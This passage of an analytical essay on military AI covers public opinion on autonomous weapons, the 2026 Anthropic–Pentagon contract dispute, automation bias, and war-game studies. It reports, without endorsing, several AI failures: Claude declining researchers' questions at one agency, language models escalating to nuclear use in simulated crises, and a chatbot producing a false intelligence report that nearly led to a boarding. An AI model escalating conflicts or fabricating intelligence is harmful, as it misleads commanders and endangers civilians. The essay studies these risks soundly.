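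That case may yet produce the clearest change. Lawmakers warned that the cuts to the civilian-protection programme were endangering service members and might be illegal (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). Current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Hegseth had overruled senior officers who advised him to keep the programme, but by August 2026 the backlash had grown enough that the Pentagon might restore part of it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). Any restoration would come after hundreds of civilian deaths.

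## Public justification and domestic support

Legislators answer to voters, so how hard they press the armed forces about AI depends partly on what the public will accept. Public justification means officials openly explain why the armed forces use AI in a particular way and what limits they have set. Advocates of safeguards argue that having to explain these decisions restrains governments. A minister who expects to defend a system on television will prefer uses that sound reasonable, such as sorting satellite images. Once the minister has announced a limit, voters can punish the government for breaking it.

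The same speeches could also make a build-up easier by weakening public resistance to it. The evidence on both possibilities comes mostly from surveys, with some from the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

### Audience costs

Political scientists call the domestic penalty for breaking a public commitment an audience cost. James Fearon based a 1994 model of international crises on this idea. Every government has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so a rival should doubt its threats. Fearon argued that a public threat is more believable because voters will think less of a leader who makes it and then backs down.

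A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a successful threat is worth v to a leader, the rival resists with probability q, and a leader who then backs down pays an audience cost a. A leader who has no intention of fighting can expect a payoff of:

(1 − q)v − qa

A leader therefore gains from bluffing only if a < (1 − q)v/q. If v is 1 and q is 0.5, this means a must be below 1. When a is above 1, only leaders who mean to fight make threats, so the rival can take the threats seriously. Fearon thought democracies could probably generate larger audience costs than autocracies, which would make their threats more reliable.

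The argument for safeguards depends on voters punishing a leader who uses a weapon after promising not to, whereas Fearon's voters punish one who threatens to use force and does not. The penalty deters only if discovery is likely enough, as with officials who hide bad test results. The public can see when a leader fails to carry out a threat of invasion, but a change to a classified drone's software could stay hidden for years.

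Experiments suggest that voters dislike broken commitments. In 2007 Michael Tomz described a foreign invasion to 1,127 American adults. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that he had threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans also gave lower ratings to a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. Breaking that promise is closer to breaking a limit on weapons than making an empty threat is.

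Historical evidence supports the theory less well. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that democracies' military threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear a penalty avoid incurring it, so the historical record will contain few cases of leaders being penalized even if the fear is real. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence.

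Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard object that leaders seldom make commitments clear enough to break, because they like to keep their options open. This objection applies well to military AI. The American directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A voter would struggle to show that the Pentagon had broken that commitment, because the Pentagon decides which level is appropriate.

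Leaders can also explain a change of mind. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who cited new information when backing down from a threat faced less public disapproval. If the same holds for limits on weapons, a leader who drops a limit could cite evidence that a rival has already built the restricted weapon. Leaders might then face the least disapproval for dropping a limit when an arms race is most intense.

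### Support for a larger programme

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI treats public trust as necessary for expanding the armed forces' use of AI. Its stated goal is trust, and it warns that without trust, commanders will not use AI effectively and the American people will not support its continued adoption. This is a reasonable goal for a defence department, but if the plan works as intended, public opposition will do less to slow the build-up, as when restraint falls in the Richardson example.

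The plan may overstate how much reassurance the public needs. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Respondents gave these ratings without any assurance from the survey about testing or oversight.

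Support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society in general, rising by 0.45 points for each one-point rise in perceived benefits. More hawkish people were also more supportive, by 0.17 points for each point on a scale of attitudes to force. Moral opposition to machines that kill made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, but it mattered for the fully autonomous system. Public resistance is therefore likely to be strongest there and weak for most of what armed forces do with AI.

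People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, a result Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may reason as states do in a security dilemma, and want a dangerous technology because others will have it. Another possibility is that people who take AI seriously rate both its risks and its uses highly. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a government that speaks frankly about AI's dangers should not assume that doing so will make voters more cautious.

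If public resistance mostly concerns fully autonomous killing, leaders have a reason to choose uses that keep a person involved, as the argument for safeguards predicts. But they could do this with little real oversight, by having an operator approve each target within seconds, and they could spend more on every other kind of military AI. Public justification might then make the mix of systems easier to defend while the total grows, and the effect on a rival would depend on which systems leaders bought.

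The effect of public justification also depends on whether voters withdraw their support when safeguards lapse. If they do, a government that uses safeguards to justify its military AI build-up has to maintain them to keep that support. The backlash against Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection is some evidence that neglecting such protections can hurt a government politically, though it came after many deaths. If a few reassuring announcements are enough to satisfy voters, the government can let the safeguards lapse and keep their support.

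### Wars with fewer casualties

Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken public restraint on war. In democracies, fear of casualties among the country's own troops makes voters reluctant to support wars and leaders reluctant to propose them. Critics of armed drones argue that fighting by remote control removes this check, and the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. In an early version of this argument, Immanuel Kant expected republics to be more peaceful partly because the citizens who decide on war must also bear its burdens.

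Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the argument on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each read about a fictional conflict in which the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. The mission's purpose also varied, from fighting terrorists to restraining an aggressive state. People were more willing to support an attack by drones, whatever its purpose, but the increase was fairly small, comparable to the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that in most circumstances using drones would probably not turn a majority against war into a majority for it. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a later book by Walsh based on several experiments, describes the effects as important but nuanced.

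A small shift matters when opinion is closely divided. If drones raised support for an attack by five points, that could turn 48 per cent into a majority but would leave 35 per cent well short of one. The experiments also asked people about a war that had been announced to them. Leaders may not need a majority for strikes that few people hear about, and operations without American casualties attract less attention.

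Leaders can also find it easier not to retaliate when they have lost a machine rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He would have faced more pressure to go ahead if a crew had died. Remote and autonomous weapons may therefore make small attacks more frequent but some of them less likely to escalate.

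The argument is weaker for a war between the United States and China. Both countries' ships, bases and cities would still be at risk, so voters could not expect a war without casualties. The argument applies better to strikes on weak opponents, or to limited clashes in which leaders expect to lose only machines.

### What changes people's minds

In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 per cent of Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons (Carpenter 2013, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families than in the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops. These results weaken the claim that only people ignorant of war object to these weapons.

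Michael Horowitz then used two survey experiments, published in 2016, to test how firm the opposition was. When he asked a convenience sample of Americans a question like Carpenter's without further context, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Other participants read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, or that they would or would not be more effective than the alternatives. Support for using the weapons rose when participants read that they would protect troops. Support for developing them also rose when participants read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. The Colgate Maroon-News article *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a lecture in which Horowitz said that moral qualms went away once adversaries had the technology.

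That last result is evidence against the idea that public opinion slows a race. If support rises when a rival arms, domestic restraint weakens just as the government gains a reason to spend more. Supporters of the weapons already seem to think in these terms. Good Authority, a political science website for general readers, reports that they mostly cited the safety of American troops or the need to protect the country from robot arms races, and that few mentioned foreign civilians.

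In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments that favoured the weapons and should also have described robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had wanted to find out how much known opposition to the weapons would weaken, and that politicians would use favourable arguments in a real debate. His experiment shows that officials can persuade people with such arguments, but it does not show who would win if opponents answered them.

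In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) examined three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they make more mistakes, that nobody is responsible for those mistakes, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers gave different groups different information about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

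| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 66% |

The first figure comes directly from the experiment, and the others are approximate conversions from its odds ratios. Odds are the share who preferred the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so 7 per cent gives odds of about 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal doubled the odds, and learning that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier multiplied them by a further factor of ten. The final increase was not statistically significant. About a third of people still preferred the human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians.

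In a separate survey, 300 people who received no information about risk guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. This helps to explain why so few people chose the autonomous drone. It also suggests that published test results could change opinion a great deal. If a ministry could show that its autonomous drone made fewer mistakes than a pilot, a majority might support the drone.

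Accountability made much less difference. Some people read only that the two risks were equal, while others also read that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths. The second group was no more likely than the first to choose the autonomous drone. Yet in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. People apparently noticed the problem but did not base their choice on it. They may have assumed that somebody would be punished anyway, or doubted that the officers would be.

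A month later, 836 of the original participants answered questions about human dignity. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when it was even modestly less likely to hit civilians. The moral objection is real but seems to depend partly on the belief that machines perform worse.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, repeated part of the exercise in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier American results probably did not depend on using insurgents as targets. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. They may have been less willing to criticise a weapon their government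 might want, although such caution would not easily explain why they responded to risk as others did.

These experiments gave participants the error rates as facts. In practice, the figures would come from a ministry that wants the weapon, and voters might not believe them. A better test of public justification would hold the claimed error rate constant and vary who had checked it, whether the ministry had published its method, and whether a critic disputed the result. If an independent check raised support far more than an official assurance did, governments would have a political reason to pay for independent checks.

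### From opinions to policy

Most survey respondents may say they dislike a weapon even though few of them would change their vote over it. Most citizens know little about military AI, and Horowitz warned that some answers may be opinions formed on the spot. Voters also cannot object to uses that are kept secret from them. Jungherr and colleagues state that they did not observe how officials or companies turn public attitudes into policy.

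Other experiments do suggest that leaders pay attention to public opinion. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that British members of parliament changed their stated views on a military deployment after seeing polling about it, and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that public opposition made military officers more wary of recommending force. Both studies measured what people said they would do about using force, so they provide little evidence about software purchases, which seldom reach the news.

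### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 an argument over software purchases reached the news. Anthropic had agreed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in 2025, and the armed forces used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* (2026), Claude was then the only AI model authorised to handle classified information. The dispute began after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic employee reportedly asked an executive at Palantir, whose software connected Claude to military users, what part Claude had played in the capture, and senior Pentagon officials took offence.

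The larger disagreement was over two contractual bans. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told his department to add language allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

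The Pentagon argued that the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. This argument has some democratic appeal, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Officials also feared that troops might die if a model refused an instruction during a mission. Amodei objected that Congress's oversight had not kept up with the technology, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He had a point about autonomous weapons, because the main American restrictions are in a department policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

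Anthropic brought two lawsuits, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked a supply-risk designation the Pentagon had made under one law. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She noted that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he declared the company a risk.

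On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, based on a 2018 procurement law that defines a supply chain risk more broadly. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence that persuaded the majority included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements on AI safety.

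The exclusion therefore remained in force in October, while Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling decided whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Congress could settle those questions for every supplier, but had not done so when Judge Lin ruled. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that Congress had left Americans' privacy to closed negotiations between the military and a few companies. The foundation, a civil liberties group, supported Anthropic in court.

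Polling gives Anthropic only partial support. Jungherr and colleagues ran their survey in January, before the ultimatum, so it is a useful baseline but cannot be used to measure the dispute's effect on opinion. Even for fully autonomous killing, the average American answer was at or above the middle of the scale, though the question described a defensive system, which probably made it more acceptable. The survey did not cover domestic surveillance. Polls on the dispute would be harder to interpret, since respondents might be judging Trump or the company as much as the weapons.

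Months of public argument changed which company could supply the tools but did not visibly narrow what the Pentagon permits itself to do. An earlier protest at Google had a similar result. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

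Audience costs had little chance to constrain the Pentagon in the Anthropic case. The bans were the company's commitments, so the Pentagon broke no promise to voters by rejecting them, and it openly asked for more freedom. Officials did have to explain themselves in public, which most procurement decisions don't require. But they said the law already set the limits, which didn't commit them to anything new.

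The appeals court's ruling may also make suppliers less willing to refuse military uses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the Pentagon could now use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it says it needs. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing, argued that companies risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Suppliers are among the few outsiders who know how the armed forces use their models. If they decide that raising questions would hurt their business, the public will hear less about uses it might have opposed.

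## Human control of AI during a crisis

A missile warning may leave a commander only a few minutes to respond, too little time for legislators or voters to take part in the decision. The last safeguard is then a person who checks the machine's report before anyone acts on it. The United States and China have said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force. Such rules can prevent escalation only if the person has enough time and information to spot an error, and enough authority to stop others from acting on it.

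### How a person can stop an error

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Oko did not use machine learning, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly causing a nuclear war.

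Petrov doubted the alarm because Oko showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds. He also knew that the system was new. This background knowledge was not in the satellite data, so a second computer analysing the same data might well have made the same mistake.

A human check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the machine. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year. If its operators catch 99 per cent of false alarms, they accept one as real every 100 years on average. If they catch half, perhaps because they see only the machine's summary, they accept one every two years on average.

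Requiring human approval to fire can also help by slowing a confrontation down. If two rival patrol drones each fire as soon as the other's radar locks on, the exchange could be over before either commander hears of it. If a person has to approve the first shot, the same encounter may become an incident that the two governments can discuss. A drone that waits for approval may be lost, although Trump's decision not to retaliate after Iran shot down a US drone in 2019 suggests that leaders can sometimes accept such a loss.

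### When the check fails

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to Air Force Times, which cites The Washington Post. One person checking 1,000 targets without a break over those 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so reviewers may have had more time than this. But the doubts that witnesses at the Tom Lantos hearing raised about rapid approvals are easy to understand at anything close to this pace.

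Giving a reviewer more time does not help if the reviewer has the wrong information. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings about the school at Minab told CNN that Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building was now a school. A reviewer who checked the coordinates against the same intelligence would have found no error. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target, and Air Force Times reports that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

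Former military officials and others interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the strike. If they are right, removing AI from the process would not have saved the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. Even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Requiring a human to check each target does little good if the military has too few people who know how to do it.

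An officer may also see the error but feel unable to act on it, because passing on a false warning at least follows procedure, while blocking a real one could lose the war. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. Officers are more likely to speak up if the rules make clear that a refusal stops the action, and if a mistaken refusal doesn't harm their careers.

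The most studied failure is automation bias. In experiments from the 1990s that Horowitz cites, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor simulated instruments. Those given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

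In a follow-up study published in 2000, the same three psychologists found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who expects a reviewer to ask how she checked an alert may therefore check it more carefully, so accountability at home could make a crisis safer. But the participants were not soldiers under threat of attack, and an officer whose superiors care mostly about speed is accountable for acting quickly rather than for checking carefully.

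Chatbots may make the problem worse because their answers come with fluent arguments. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research, published in January 2026, in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default manner made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. It is therefore risky to give such a tool to an analyst who already suspects a ship.

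People also make the reverse error and ignore a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

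Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose three operators review 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, 50 of which are wrong.

| Operator | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: catches 80% of errors, rejects 2% of correct advice | 10 | 19 |
| Deferential: catches 20% of errors, rejects no correct advice | 40 | 0 |
| Distrustful: catches 90% of errors, rejects 30% of correct advice | 5 | 285 |

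If the system recommends strikes, the operator who defers to it is the most dangerous of the three, because a target missed in a crisis can usually be struck later. If the system's job is to recognise false alarms or airliners, the operator who distrusts it could be more dangerous. A rule that a person must approve every attack addresses only the first case. It would not have helped aboard the USS Vincennes, where people made the decision. A rule requiring a pause whenever the crew and the machine disagree might have helped, if there was time to pause.

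### How experience with AI affects trust

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to see how these errors vary with knowledge of AI. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

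This is a problem for a military that is adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Quick access and a short course could move many of them from mild suspicion to overconfidence. The experiment cannot establish this, because it compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. The participants were also ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and trained officers might behave differently.

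Describing the aid to participants as highly competent also had an effect. A good test record could therefore lead operators to check less. Suppose testing cuts a system's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, but operators who have heard about the improvement now catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 80. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get through would rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Testing still helps if operators keep checking, so testers should measure the operators and the system together, and do so again after every large improvement.

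Horowitz's 2026 article extends the idea from individuals to whole technologies by comparing how effective people think a system is with how effective it really is. Early on, enthusiasm tends to make people overestimate the system, and automation bias is likely. Accidents and disappointments may then lead them to underestimate it, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. With enough experience, perceived and actual effectiveness converge, a stage he calls calibrated.

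His example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who still preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles after better breech-loaders had become reliable. This preference probably hurt their army's performance. A modern commander might similarly ignore a warning system that could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz thinks the first stage carries the greatest risk for strategic stability. Operators may believe a false warning, or leaders may take chances in a crisis because they think AI lets them see everything the other side is doing. He allows that a small trust gap could help guard against automation bias in missile warning. The danger is greatest when armed forces are keen enough to deploy a system whose faults researchers have not yet fixed. That description fits the policy in Hegseth's January memo, although the memo was not mainly about nuclear weapons.

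The three stages organise the problem but do not predict when any particular army will reach calibration. Rapid change may keep postponing it, because an operator who has learned one model's weaknesses over six months has to learn some of them again when the supplier replaces the model.

### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Horowitz's argument concerns both experience and second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He argues that the more confident a state is in this ability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

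While a government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real, one that expects to lose everything in the first half hour has reason to want faster warning, automatic launch procedures, or officers with advance permission to fire. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by such measures than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a long-range torpedo, could come from a belief that it would lose a conventional war.

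The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and a submarine fleet, yet it developed Perimeter, a system that by most accounts could pass on launch authority if a nuclear attack killed or cut off the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Soviet leaders seem to have worried less about losing their missiles than about losing the people who would order a launch. Confidence in a second strike therefore depends on the command system as well as the weapons. Some automation might even have given leaders more time to decide, since a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less need to fire on a doubtful warning.

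AI could itself destroy the confidence that Horowitz's argument depends on. Drones might track mobile missile launchers continuously, and sensors in narrow straits might follow submarines. He doubts that either would work well soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a weapon arrives, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and cannot easily communicate. But well before the technology is mature, a nervous government will probably act on what it fears its rival can do.

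Safeguards in one country do not necessarily keep humans in control in another. The United States could keep skilled officers at every step of its nuclear procedures and still push North Korea towards automation by getting better at finding North Korean launchers. Testing the US surveillance system more carefully would only add to North Korea's fear of losing them.

The type of government may matter as well. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that they might like a system that leaves fewer people between the leader and a launch. But he also notes that leaders generally hate to lose control over escalation and that armed forces want their weapons to work, which should make both cautious. He was a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, so he has seen that caution himself, though in only one country. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence for an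 empirical judgement, because so few states have used modern AI in or around their nuclear forces.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Because there is so little evidence from real forces, some researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

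All five models, which are now far out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most erratic. Such results have added to distrust of the technology. SOFX's *Why the military can't trust generative AI* lists, among the barriers to using it in defence, war games in which models suggested nuclear responses.

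Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave way or surrendered, even when losing, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

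GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when a deadline approached. This suggests that a model's behaviour in one set-up is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have greatly underestimated how aggressive the model could be.

If the 21 games were independent, nuclear use in 20 of them would be compatible with a true rate of about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. They were not really independent, since the same three models played all of them under rules designed by one researcher. Results in such games depend heavily on the rules. A long list of nuclear options, for example, may prompt a model to choose them, and the model faces no real consequences for doing so.

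Comparing models with people on the same problem is more informative. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts who role-played in teams advising on a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many points, but their choices could be more aggressive, and those choices shifted substantially when the researchers changed the scenario. The models in that study are also old.

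Armed forces mostly use language models to summarise intelligence, draft documents and suggest options, and a person can reject any of it. Simulations in which a model plays a president leave that person out, so they are most informative about the model's advice. If four of the five options a model offers are violent, a commander may choose freely and still make a more violent decision than a human staff would have produced.

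Payne's games cannot show how often people would restrain an aggressive model, or how often they would eventually give in to its confident advice. A more useful experiment would give real staff officers AI advice in a simulated crisis, plant errors in some of the advice, and count how many errors the officers caught. Some officers should have a tight deadline and others plenty of time.

### The Chinese cargo ship

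On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a real case of a staff relying on a chatbot. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report during the war with Iran that spring wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began preparing to intercept it.

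The error started when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air.

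Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

People made every decision in this sequence. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest, and the commanders could have asked where the claim came from. The report's standard format probably made these checks less likely, because officers are used to trusting such reports. The late review succeeded where the earlier checks had failed, but it had time that a missile warning might not allow. A ship takes hours or days to reach port, and rechecking the evidence in that time would not lose a war.

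No common safeguard existed that would likely have caught the error earlier. According to Hindustan Times, intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. A former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Directive 3000.09 would not have helped, because a chatbot that reads manifests is not a weapon. Another source, cited by the Greek news site Newsit, said there was no real guidance on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

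One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error since the tools spread through the government. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources said that younger analysts, who are used to AI, were more likely to trust it without enough questioning, and some older officials thought AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. Horowitz hopes that people who grow up with algorithms will judge them better. The remarks about younger analysts suggest otherwise, though they are only impressions. People who use AI daily may learn how to get an answer but not when it is likely to be false, which would fit the middle of the curve in Horowitz's experiment with Kahn.

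Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed a threat. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was bound, so the idea that it was taking nuclear parts to Iran is a guess. Nobody has identified the chatbot, the officials who stopped the operation, or what made them look again. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Dozens of outlets repeated the account, but their reports do not make it more certain because they all relied on the same four anonymous sources.

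One source said the report "almost started a war", which is possible, but an earlier case suggests a less dramatic outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The Chinese government was furious, and the episode soured relations for years, but it did not lead to fighting. AI played no part in that American intelligence error. A boarding in 2026 would have been riskier, because it would have involved armed troops in the middle of a war, and China's navy is now far stronger.

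Labelling the AI-produced passages in intelligence reports and linking each important claim to the intercept or document behind it would be fairly inexpensive, and would probably have exposed the error sooner. A second analyst could then check the source instead of the summary. Armed forces would have to accept that some reports would take longer. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that AI's advantages for the US military become risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

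## What a rival can infer from another state's safeguards

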